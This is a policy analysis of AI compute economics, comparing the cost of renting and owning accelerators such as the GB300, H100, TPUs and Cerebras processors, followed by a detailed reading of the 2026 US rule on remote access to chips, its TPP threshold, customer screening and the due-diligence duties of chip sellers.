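The $6.75 column makes owning look better than it is. One-year rents fall as newer chips arrive, and Nishball and colleagues expect a provider that keeps renting out a GB300 on short contracts to earn an average of only slightly more than $4.00 over the chip's life. A developer that needs the machines for years should therefore compare the cost of owning with about $4.00.

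The ownership costs are also somewhat too low for a frontier cluster, because they omit the core switches that join racks together and most of the storage. For the earlier GB200, SemiAnalysis found that networking, storage and other items raised a hyperscaler's cost from $3.1 million to $3.9 million per rack. The same proportional increase would bring a GB300 to about $87,000 per GPU. If the colocation fee excludes electricity, as wholesale rates often do, power adds about 20 cents an hour at average US industrial prices. With both corrections, five years of ownership at 10% costs about $3.34 an hour, and the break-even against a $4.00 rent rises from 72% to 84%.

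A developer that builds its own data center instead of using colocation faces similar costs. Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost of a frontier data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $14 billion is for everything except the computing hardware. A GB300's share of that $14 billion is about $27,000. Buildings last much longer than chips, so Epoch AI uses an annual charge of 13% of capital cost for buildings and 24% for servers. The building therefore costs about $3,500 per GPU per year before power and staff. Estimates of the total capital cost vary a lot. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia had said $50 billion to $60 billion.

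Frontier developers should have little trouble reaching 84% utilization, because they can fill gaps between training runs with experiments and inference, and they never seem to have enough computing. On these figures, most of them ought to own their machines, yet OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything. A cluster of 100,000 GB300s would cost about $8 billion, excluding the building, and a company that lacks the money or can borrow it only at a high rate may be better off renting at $4.00.

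### Cheaper hardware also lowers rents

The example in which capital cost falls from $50,000 to $30,000 wrongly assumes that the rent stays at $3. Cloud companies buy accelerators too, so if the price falls for everyone and providers compete for customers, they will pass most of the saving on.

At $50,000 per accelerator, the $3 hourly rent was 1.33 times the owner's cost of $2.26 per calendar hour. At $30,000, the owner's cost falls to $1.54, and if providers keep the same markup, the rent falls to $2.04. The break-even utilization is 75% in both cases, because it equals the ownership cost divided by the rent. An innovation that halves both therefore doesn't change whether renting or owning is cheaper.

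The adjustment takes time. Customers with five-year contracts keep paying the old rent, so anyone who buys the new hardware in the meantime, including a new cloud company, has an advantage until those contracts expire.

Rents can also change without new hardware. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the one-year rent for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU. An H100 cost a hyperscaler about $31,000, including networking and storage. With $4,000 a year for operations and the same four-year loan at 10%, the break-even utilization fell from 93% to 67% in five months. The shortage improved the economics of owning an H100, a chip then several years old, more than most new designs could.

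### What could change the ratio

The provider's profit is the most obvious part of the gap between rent and cost, but it is small for specialized AI clouds. Nishball and colleagues calculate that a specialized cloud borrowing at 5.6% keeps 14.8% of its revenue as pre-tax profit, while one borrowing at 10% keeps 5.4%. A developer that could run the machines equally well and borrow on the same terms would therefore save about 5% to 15% of the rent by owning.

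Hyperscalers seem to earn more. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that Google Cloud earned $11.12 billion in operating income on $30.71 billion in revenue, a margin of 36%, up from about 24% a year earlier. The margin on a frontier cluster could be quite different, because that figure also covers software and ordinary business computing, and large customers can usually negotiate lower prices. Still, if hyperscalers earn anything like 36% on their biggest AI contracts, those customers have a strong reason to buy their own machines.

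A difference in interest rates can outweigh the provider's profit. CoreWeave paid 5.9% on a loan for a project in which Meta had committed to pay for the computing, because lenders relied on Meta's credit. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 10% in July 2026, and by November investors wanted 15% to 16%, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). In the table, five years of ownership costs $2.64 an hour at 5.9% and $3.19 at 15%, or 21% more. A developer that could borrow only at 15% might do better to rent from a provider that borrows at 5.9%, even after paying the provider's profit.

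If a developer's own borrowing rate fell from 15% to 5.9%, it would save as much as it would from a 21% discount on the hardware. Only that developer would get the saving, so there would be no reason for rents to fall too. A successful share offering or a good credit rating could therefore do more than a new chip that every cloud can buy to lead OpenAI or Anthropic to own their hardware.

Running the machines badly is expensive too. In a cluster with tens of thousands of GPUs, something fails every few hours, and the training run has to restart from its last saved state. A SemiAnalysis calculator puts the lost computing at about 13.5% in a scenario with a failure every 4.8 hours and at 28% in one with a failure every 2.9 hours. An inexperienced owner who lost 28% while a good provider lost 13.5% would pay about 21% more per useful hour. Vendors could narrow this gap by selling fully assembled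 and tested systems and helping owners run them.

Scale matters less than hyperscalers' discounts and more efficient data centers might suggest. SemiAnalysis argued in an earlier analysis of the H100 that hosting was a minor expense next to the servers, so even an operator that ran its data centers relatively poorly could compete. If smaller sites could run efficiently, that would help medium-sized developers, universities and companies that fine-tune models. It would do little for frontier developers because they already need more machines than the smallest efficient site could hold.

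Simpler cooling would make little difference to the price of computing. Data Gravity cites an estimate of about $50,000 for the liquid-cooling parts in a GB300 rack, 1% of the rack's price. Under the assumptions in Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site, electricity costs about $590 million a year, 7% of the $8.5 billion total. Cooling and other overheads account for only an eighth of that electricity cost. Chips that stayed cool in ordinary buildings could still save time, since a developer could install them in more existing data centers.

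### Google's TPUs outside Google's cloud

Google's TPU is the only alternative to Nvidia's chips that has been used to train frontier models and is also sold for customers' own data centers. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs. For years outside developers could only rent them, but Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* reports that Google delivered the first systems to customers' data centers in the second quarter of 2026. The current generation has one version for training, the TPU 8t, and another for inference, the TPU 8i.

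Sales of Google's TPUs are growing quickly. TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth by the third quarter, according to Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPUs in the second half of 2026, 3.2 in 2027 and 4.2 in 2028, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. For comparison, OpenAI's entire fleet was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The forecast implies a price of about $26 billion per gigawatt, somewhat below Epoch AI's $30 billion for the computing hardware in a typical frontier site.

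Google sells each system with its networking, storage and software, which removes much of the work of designing a cluster. That should help developers with less experience of running data centers. Competition from Google may also get buyers better terms on Nvidia's chips. SemiAnalysis claims that customers gain from adopting TPUs even before turning one on, presumably because having an alternative helps them bargain with Nvidia. But cloud companies can bargain the same way, so much of that gain will reach renters too.

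Because Google both rents out and sells TPUs, it largely decides whether renting or buying them is cheaper. If Google Cloud had spare capacity, Google could lower the rent. If it ran short of data centers, it could make buying the systems more attractive to customers with their own space. Morgan Stanley expects a gross margin of 30% on the systems, so it doesn't expect Google to sell them near cost.

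Many of these systems will also go to companies that rent them out. One of Google's three routes to customers is a cloud joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Google also tried to interest specialized clouds such as CoreWeave and Crusoe in hosting TPUs. The Information, a technology news site, reports that those talks largely failed, and that Lambda, Nebius and CoreWeave are closely tied to Nvidia, their main supplier and a key investor. Google instead guaranteed billions of dollars of leases and debt so that a smaller company, Fluidstack, could help deliver TPUs to Anthropic.

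Anthropic will probably be the main test. It already uses TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs for training and inference, with Amazon as its primary training partner, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had signed for multiple gigawatts of next-generation TPU capacity, starting in 2027, for its frontier models. ITPro puts the capacity at 3.5 gigawatts, mostly in the United States. A cloud company could screen Anthropic only if Anthropic rents those machines rather than buying them.

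Both large renters may go further and have chips made to their own designs. The Information has reported talks between Anthropic and Samsung about manufacturing a custom chip, and talks by OpenAI to put its own chips, called Jalapeño, in a data center of the energy developer SB Energy. A chip that only one developer can use would lower that developer's costs without lowering anyone's rent, so it could change the ratio, unlike a chip on general sale. Cloud companies would not normally stock such a chip, so the developer would have to own it or find a partner willing to buy it for one customer.

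### Cerebras

The American company Cerebras makes a processor from a whole silicon wafer, which other manufacturers would cut into dozens of chips. Data moves across a single piece of silicon much faster than between separate GPUs. The processor can take the parameters of a very large model from external memory one layer at a time, so engineers do not have to divide the model among many chips. An owner could therefore need fewer machines and fewer specialists.

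Cerebras's processors can train language models, but the publicly known training runs on them are far smaller than frontier runs. The largest open model Cerebras released in 2023 had 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 260 billion tokens, which works out to 2 × 10²² FLOP. Grok 4's training run used about 25,000 times as much compute. Other groups have since trained larger models on Cerebras machines, but no leading developer is known to have used them for a frontier run.

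The main commercial demand is for inference, where the processor's speed lets a model answer users very quickly. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to take up to 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity through 2028, in a deal worth more than $10 billion. Cerebras also sells machines for customers' own buildings, but OpenAI is buying a service that Cerebras will run. The largest known order for this hardware is therefore for rented capacity, and even if OpenAI used it for training, Cerebras could still screen OpenAI as a customer.

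### Photonic and analog chips

Photonic chips calculate with light. A component dims a beam by a set amount, which multiplies one number by another, and combining beams adds the results. Analog electronic chips do something similar with currents that flow through memory cells, which each store a parameter as electrical resistance. Both designs could in principle use much less energy than a digital chip for the multiplications that make up most of a language model's computation.

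Both have trouble with precision because light and currents are noisy. The chip also has to convert its results to digital form, which uses some of the energy it saved. A trained model can often tolerate small errors, but training is harder because it changes each parameter by tiny amounts over many steps, and noise can swamp those changes. In analog memory, each change also means rewriting a cell, which is slow and imprecise and gradually wears out some types of cell. Inference can run without rewriting cells once the parameters are stored.

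One of the most advanced photonic results came from the American company Lightmatter, which published it in *Nature* in April 2025. Its processor ran existing image and language models with nearly the accuracy of a digital chip, at about 65 trillion operations per second on 80 watts. An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion per second on 700 watts, so the older digital chip was both faster and more energy-efficient. Lightmatter has put most of its commercial effort into optical links between ordinary chips. In Germany, Q.ANT has delivered photonic processors to a supercomputing center near Munich for research. No photonic or analog chip is known to have trained a large language model.

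Even if these designs eventually worked for training and used no power, they would cut the annual cost by less than a third, unless they were also cheaper to make. Electricity is 7% of that cost, and the building and its electrical equipment, which a developer sizes to the power the chips draw, might be another fifth. Cloud companies would also have as much reason to install these chips as anyone else.

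### Why many developers would keep renting

Fast obsolescence is a good reason to rent. Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year under its standard assumptions, but about $13 billion if the computing hardware lasts only three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. A developer on a one-year contract can move to newer chips and leave the provider with the old ones, but it pays nearly 70% more for that freedom ($6.75 rather than $4.00). A developer that signs for five or six years at a fixed price has no such protection, because it must keep paying for the old chips whatever happens to their value.

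Older chips may also hold their value better than buyers fear. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for open-weight models, which often run well on older GPUs, keeps those GPUs useful after a new generation arrives. Ornn sells data on computing prices, so it has an interest in the market, but the rise in H100 rental prices in early 2026 supports its view. A frontier developer can also move its aging training chips to inference. Obsolescence is therefore a smaller obstacle to owning than it once seemed.

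Scarcity is a more immediate obstacle to owning. Nishball and colleagues describe data centers as the main bottleneck in 2025, chips in early 2026 and financing by mid-2026. SemiAnalysis found that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year. A developer that decides to own must find chips, power, a building and a loan at roughly the same time, while an established provider may already have all four. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), long contracts are not always cheaper than renting on demand because some customers pay extra to be sure of getting machines.

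Scarcity can make renting unattractive too. Some specialized clouds have asked customers on one-year contracts to pay up to 100% in advance, which can cover the whole cost of building a cluster that the provider then keeps. Anyone with that much cash would prefer to buy, if the chips and the space were available.

Some hardware is hard to get outside its maker's cloud. Amazon has supplied its Trainium chips mainly through its own cloud, so a developer that trains on them, as Anthropic does, is normally a cloud customer whatever the price of owning. The same was true of Google's TPUs until 2026. A company with a better chip can keep training on it in its own cloud by not selling the chip, and cloud screening would then work well for that chip. But the company could later decide to sell, as Google did, without needing a regulator's approval.

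GPU rents rose over 2026 as a whole, and Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, expected higher borrowing costs and local opposition to construction to raise the cost of providing AI further. But in late November Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by almost 30%. Brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed. If the six-year rent for a GB300 also fell by almost 30%, it would be about $2.84 an hour, and a developer that bought its own chips with a five-year loan at 10% could not match that even if it used them every hour of the year.

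Developers that already own their machines would not return to the cloud in that case, because they have already paid for them. They would be more likely to rent out the machines they do not need, as xAI did with Colossus 1, and would then have their own customers to screen.

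## How far does the 2026 US rule on remote access to chips fill the gap?

The 2026 remote access rule makes it much harder for Chinese companies to rent powerful clusters outside the United States. But it provides almost no information about frontier training by American developers, whether they rent or own their machines.

### Why renting was not an export

For many years, American export controls restricted where a chip went but generally not who used it over a network. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security said in an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau treated it as an export when a company shipped hardware abroad or let people abroad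 download software. A foreign customer who only used software on an American server did not receive hardware or download software.

This position mattered much more after the chip export restrictions of October 2022, because Chinese companies could still rent the chips they could not buy. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how companies such as Singapore-based Megaspeed built data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

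The new rule still controls the movement of chips, but a supplier now needs a license if the chips will serve certain customers remotely. The rule does not classify renting out computing as an export. Wiley concludes that it narrows the old exemption considerably but does not entirely overturn it.

### When a supplier needs a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a license to export covered chips, reexport them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country, if they have "knowledge" that the chips will be used in a data center that will give certain companies a significant volume of computing power. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country on the US arms embargo list. The list has more than 20 countries,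 including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bureau decides each application case by case.

As in the 2024 proposed rule, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so a Chinese company would gain little by renting through a reseller in Singapore. The license requirement also applies to computing supplied "for" a listed-country company, which should cover a foreign contractor that trains a model on that company's behalf.

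The rule applies whether or not a service counts as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). A financing company's lease of accelerators to a developer may or may not be IaaS, but if the developer is Chinese and the machines are in Malaysia, the lease would probably need a license, either as remote access or as a transfer of the chips. The rule also closes the 2024 proposal's gap for foreign subsidiaries, at least for the customers it covers. An American cloud company's Irish subsidiary would need permission to supply a large cluster in Dublin to a Chinese developer, but not to a German one.

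A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The bureau considers the risk of diversion from these countries higher than normal. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the supplier must report them monthly.

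The Commerce Department issued the 2026 rule as an interim final rule, which took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This is a firmer legal basis than that of the 2024 proposal, which relied on a national emergency that must be renewed every year.

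### How much computing is "significant"?

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP, a score that US export controls give to each chip. It depends on the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions × number of bits in each input

The formula includes the 2 because chipmakers count each step as two operations. TPP is thus the advertised peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its score is the same. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts.

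The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, which would have cost a hyperscaler roughly $24 million. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech had remote access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips, which would be roughly seven times the threshold if they were B200s.

This is far below the scale of frontier training. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, and would need more than 50 years to match Grok 4's training run. But a cluster just under the threshold could still produce a useful model, since it could complete the main training of V3, DeepSeek's leading model of late 2024, in five months. DeepSeek reported that this training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on chips with about the same peak speed as the H100.

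TPP measures speed, whereas the 10²⁶ threshold in Executive Order 14110 measured total computation. A data center operator can calculate TPP from the number and type of chips before a customer starts using them, and doesn't have to track chip-hours or decide whether the work is training. But the license requirement also applies to companies that only want to run finished models. The Bureau of Industry and Security intended this, since it mentions both training and running advanced models in its explanation.

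### Splitting a cluster between data centers

A customer might try to stay under the threshold by renting from several sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by splitting one customer's cluster between two linked buildings.

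The rule is less clear when the customer connects the sites. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of three unrelated companies and uses its own software to train one model on all of them. The sites share the work of training, but the operators don't balance load with one another and need not know about one another. The bureau could argue that the sites work as a unified whole, and an operator could reply that it didn't know they were linked.

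This uncertainty probably doesn't matter much for frontier training. A developer who split 100,000 H100s into pieces below the threshold would need more than 130 data centers and would have to train across slow connections between them. Splitting is more practical for inference or for many smaller experiments, which don't need constant communication between sites.

Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the machines that serve listed-country customers separate from the rest. It also describes the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for industry comments. It is unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all listed-country customers of a data center together. The bureau's explanation refers to access for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. If the threshold applies to the combined total, a site with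 ten Chinese customers using 100 H100s each would need a license.

### Later changes and existing customers

The rule also applies if a data center changes customers after the chips arrive. American export regulations treat a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item does not move. If an operator in Thailand bought accelerators to serve local banks and later rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer, the operator would need a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a company that took no part in the original sale.

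This gives the company operating the machines a continuing duty much like customer screening. The chipmaker may know of no Chinese customers at the time of the sale, and only the operator will learn of later ones.

Data centers that were providing listed-country companies with significant computing power before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". The main threat is therefore to their supply of new chips, which is serious for a growing cloud company but less so for an operator that plans to run its current machines until they wear out.

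The legal status of earlier rentals is also in dispute. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's statements about past deployments contestable, while Wiley writes that before this rule, export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in restricted countries. The advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 would presumably help an operator that the government accused of breaking the law before November 2026.

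### Checks on customers and the exception for recommender systems

Chip exporters and data centers must investigate their customers, including whether persons in the listed countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control them. This is customer screening in practice, though the rule never uses the 2024 proposal's terms. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) summarizes it as requiring overseas data centers that serve companies in those countries to identify their end users.

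The license requirement depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, not on the 25% ownership test in the 2024 proposal. A Singapore company with a 30% Chinese shareholder would therefore not necessarily need a license, although the operator should look into who controls it. The rule is harder to apply to a company that Chinese founders move to Singapore, with no Chinese parent but with most of its engineers still in Beijing. The operator would have to decide where that company's headquarters really are.

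The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those choosing products for an online shop or posts for a social network. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that these do not pose the same security threat. The exception lets Chinese retailers and social media companies keep serving users abroad, but the accelerators used for recommender systems can usually train a language model too.

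If a customer switched from recommender systems to language models, the data center would need a license, but someone would have to notice the switch. Billing records would show the same number of chips for the same number of hours. Power and network measurements might show a difference, but researchers have mostly tested whether such methods can tell training from inference, and recommender systems have to be trained too. An operator could ask the customer to promise not to change how it uses the chips, which would at least make it harder for the customer to claim a misunderstanding later.

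### Which developers the rule reaches

The table tests the rule's coverage by asking where the developer is based and whether it rents or owns its accelerators.

| Developer | Rents computing | Owns accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Based in a listed country or Macau, or has its ultimate parent there | New license requirement above 12,000,000 TPP, but probably not for data centers in the United States | License already required to obtain the chips |
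| Based anywhere else | Outside the remote access control | Outside the remote access control |

The restriction in the upper right cell predates the rule. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that on 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that sellers need a license to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is Chinese, even if the buyer is a subsidiary outside China. The headline adds that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap.

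A Chinese developer that stopped renting and tried to buy would therefore need a license for a single chip rather than for several hundred. It may be able to get a license for some chips. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows certain sales to China if, among other conditions, the buyer uses rigorous know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. That condition requires the chips' owner to screen other users but not to report its own training.

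The bottom row contains OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which account for most of the frontier training discussed so far. The rule would not require a license or a report from their cloud providers, so moving from renting to owning would not change how it treats them. The five largest AI data centers known in November 2026 are also all in the United States, where no export takes place.

Those five countries are the one partial exception. If Meta built its own data center in Malaysia, for example, its chip supplier would have to report the shipments, and a French developer that did the same would need a license. The US government would therefore learn that the hardware existed, even if the developer owned all of it, but not what the developer trained.

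The rule could make a large difference to Chinese training in Southeast Asia. The DayOne Nusajaya site in Malaysia, for example, should have roughly 640 times the threshold. If a single Chinese customer used even 1% of the site's capacity, the operator would need a license.

### Data centers on American soil

The bureau describes the rule as covering "overseas data centers" in the summary but "data centers, wherever located" in the background section. The second phrase might suggest that a Chinese company also needs permission to rent a cluster in Texas.

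It probably does not. The license requirement applies to an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. If Nvidia sells accelerators to a cloud company in Texas, and the cloud company rents them to a Chinese customer over the internet, the chips never leave the United States and none of those three things happens. "Wherever located" most likely means any foreign country, including allies. The department's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), likewise describes the target as data centers in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.)

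A Chinese developer that can no longer rent 10,000 accelerators in Malaysia might rent them in the United States instead, unless another restriction applied, such as the Entity List. The 2026 rule therefore gives Chinese customers a reason to prefer American data centers. The US government has the most power to inspect the machines there, but with the 2024 proposal dormant, it has not required anyone to tell it about them.

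An American provider might refuse the business to avoid political trouble. The government could also change the legal position fairly quickly, by finalizing the identification part of the 2024 proposal or by getting clearer authority from Congress.

### How the rule would score unconventional chips

The rule covers advanced chips and the computers that contain them, using existing categories of the US control list. Morrison Foerster lists these as 3A090 (except its entry on high-bandwidth memory), 4A090 and some related items. A chip normally falls under 3A090 if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if its performance per unit of area is high enough. The category is not limited to GPUs, so Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are scored in the same way.

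Cerebras' wafer-scale processor also fits the TPP formula because it is a digital chip. Cerebras advertises 125,000 trillion operations per second for its current model. At 16 bits, that would give each processor a TPP of 2,000,000, and six would reach the threshold. The TPP would be lower if the advertised speed includes calculations that the processor skips because one of the numbers is zero, since the formula does not count those. Either way, a frontier cluster made of these processors would be far over the threshold.

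Photonic and analog chips are harder to classify. The 3A090 entry refers to digital processing units, and a chip that multiplies with light or electric current arguably does the multiplication outside such units. The formula also uses a bit length, which is not obvious for a noisy analog signal. The bureau could use the bit length of the chip's digital inputs. On that basis, Lightmatter's photonic processor, which performs 65 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, would score about 1,040. That is below the usual minimum for the category, so a data center might install any number of these processors without using a covered chip.

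This isn't urgent while such hardware remains unproven for training, but a fast photonic chip could one day be useful for it and still have a low or disputed score. The bureau would then need to revise the formula or add a new category.

The chip must also have enough connection to the United States. The rule drops the usual allowance for foreign products with only a small share of American parts, and the bureau's existing controls reach many chips made abroad with American technology. A Chinese company that designs its own accelerator would have trouble getting it made in Taiwan, because the rule gives foundries fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not a restricted data center chip. The rule would not cover an accelerator designed and made entirely without American technology, or a data center that used only such accelerators. This strengthens Tan's earlier warning that restrictions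 on cloud access could lead foreign data centers to buy Chinese chips.

### Reactions and enforcement

In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule an important step in keeping chips "out of ill-intentioned hands". China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Morrison Foerster told clients that some of the changes were unexpected and would have major implications for many industries.

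The announcement states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented, according to TechSpot. He inferred that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end".

If McGuire is right, an agency that did not want the rule now has to run it. The bureau will review license applications case by case, which gives it a lot of freedom. It could refuse nearly every Chinese customer, or approve most of them and use the applications mainly as a source of information. The second approach would come closer to the original idea of customer screening. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter controls on chips, but President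 Trump may hesitate to impose them while he is trying to keep a trade truce with China.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would give the department direct authority over rented computing by extending US export controls to remote access. The department would no longer have to rely on the movement of a chip. That would make it easier to cover Chinese customers of data centers in the United States, and harder for operators to argue that a change of customer is not a transfer. ABC News reported in mid-November 2026 that the bill had passed the House. It had not become law, and it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

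A second bill deals more directly with American providers. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that Moolenaar and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026 because foreign adversaries could still rent restricted chips from cloud companies based in the United States. The bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The Stored Communications Act created doubt about disclosing customer records under the 2024 proposal, and the new bill could remove some of it. However, a provider could still stay silent to keep a large customer happy.

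## Could sellers of AI accelerators screen their buyers instead?

A developer that stops renting accelerators still has to get them from someone, and the seller could ask many of the questions a cloud company would ask. At frontier scale, the seller would usually know the answers already, because nobody buys billions of dollars' worth of chips anonymously. But US law requires sellers to check their buyers mainly to keep chips away from certain countries. If an American developer buys chips for a data center in the United States, the seller doesn't have to report the sale to anyone.

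### What an exporter must check

An exporter of advanced accelerators must find out where they are going, who will ultimately use them (the end user) and for what purpose (the end use). The answers determine whether the exporter needs a license. It must also look into red flags, which are signs that a buyer may be hiding something. If it can't resolve one, it should ask the government for advice or apply for a license.

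The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 red flags for AI chips. One is a customer that received no such chips before October 2022, when the export restrictions began. Another is a buyer that wants a large number of accelerators delivered to a home. The list also includes buyers that share an address with a company on a US blacklist or won't disclose where their ultimate parent is based, and customers that rent out computing but can't affirm that their own users are not headquartered in China. A red flag is only a reason to ask more questions, and xAI would have raised one because it started in 2023 and so had received no chips before October 2022.

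The guidance also suggests that the seller examine a new customer's ownership and date of incorporation, and get a signed certificate stating who will use the chips, where and for what. It suggests getting written confirmation from the data center that the end user is allowed to operate there and that the site has enough power, cooling and space for the servers. The bureau recommends visiting the site or hiring an independent auditor, and applying more scrutiny to sites that can run over 10 megawatts of these servers. Judging by the power use of OpenAI's fleet, 10 megawatts would supply about 9,000 H100s. In 100 days, those chips could perform roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a sixteenth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

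Most of this is advice, and exporters may use other checks. But ignoring the red flags is risky because export law's broad definition of "knowledge" applies here too.

### Sales inside the United States

A seller needs no export license to supply accelerators to an American developer for use in the United States. Export law also does not require the seller to verify the developer's identity, ask about training or notify the government.

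A seller may not go ahead with a domestic sale if it knows that the buyer plans to export the chips illegally. Some of the red flags therefore cover domestic customers, and the guidance suggests that sellers warn them about the export rules and ask them for a certificate too. But these checks are meant to catch future illegal exports, so if OpenAI bought 100,000 accelerators for a site in Texas and answered every question honestly, the seller would have no reason to investigate further.

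Executive Order 14110 required buyers of very large clusters to report their purchases to the government. Since Trump revoked the order, the government has had no general way to learn about these purchases, although the seller's invoice shows the number of chips and the delivery address.

### Approving a site before delivery

The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) sets out the Data Center Validated End User program, which went much further than asking sellers to be careful. It let the Bureau of Industry and Security approve some foreign data centers in advance, so that suppliers could ship chips to them without applying for a license each time. The program excluded sites in countries on the US arms embargo list.

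An applicant had to give the government a list of its current and potential customers, describe its dealings with blacklisted organizations, explain its security, and state how much computing each intended use required. It also had to accept on-site reviews by US officials, and the host country's government had to give assurances about safe use. After approval, the applicant would report twice a year on its stock of chips, its use of computing, and its customers. It could move the chips between its own approved sites, but needed separate permission to pass them to another company.

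These duties fall on the operator of the site, so they would also work for a developer that owns its data center and has no customers. The twice-yearly account of how the operator uses its computing is close to a training report. The operator writes this account itself, but officials can at least visit and compare it with the machines.

Companies would apply because approval gets them chips faster. A developer in Texas can already buy chips without a license, so it would have no reason to apply. A domestic version would have to be legally required or offer some other reward, such as quicker permits.

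### From the chip designer to the data center

Large customers often deal with the chip designer directly, but an accelerator can change hands several times before anyone uses it. For example, Nvidia might sell GPUs to a server maker, which builds them into servers and sells these to a distributor. A financing company might then buy the servers and lease them to a developer, which installs them in a rented data hall.

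| Seller | Buyer | What the seller usually knows | How the developer's identity can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Server maker | Type and number of chips, and the intended customer for large orders | The server maker builds for stock or changes customers |
| Server maker | Distributor | Type of server, delivery address | The distributor has no customer yet, or names a false one |
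| Distributor | Financing company | Who pays, where to deliver | The company that pays is not the one that will use the servers |
| Financing company | Developer | Who leases the servers, for how long | The developer rents them out, moves them or lets another company use them |

The distributor is the weakest point, because it may buy the servers before it knows who will want them. The guidance suggests asking whether a buyer will use the chips, keep them in stock or resell them, and to whom. But an honest distributor buying for stock cannot yet name the final customer, and the guidance does not suggest that it send the name to the chip designer later. The financing company is less of a problem. Its name may be on the invoice, but it will normally know the developer well, since it depends on the developer's rent.

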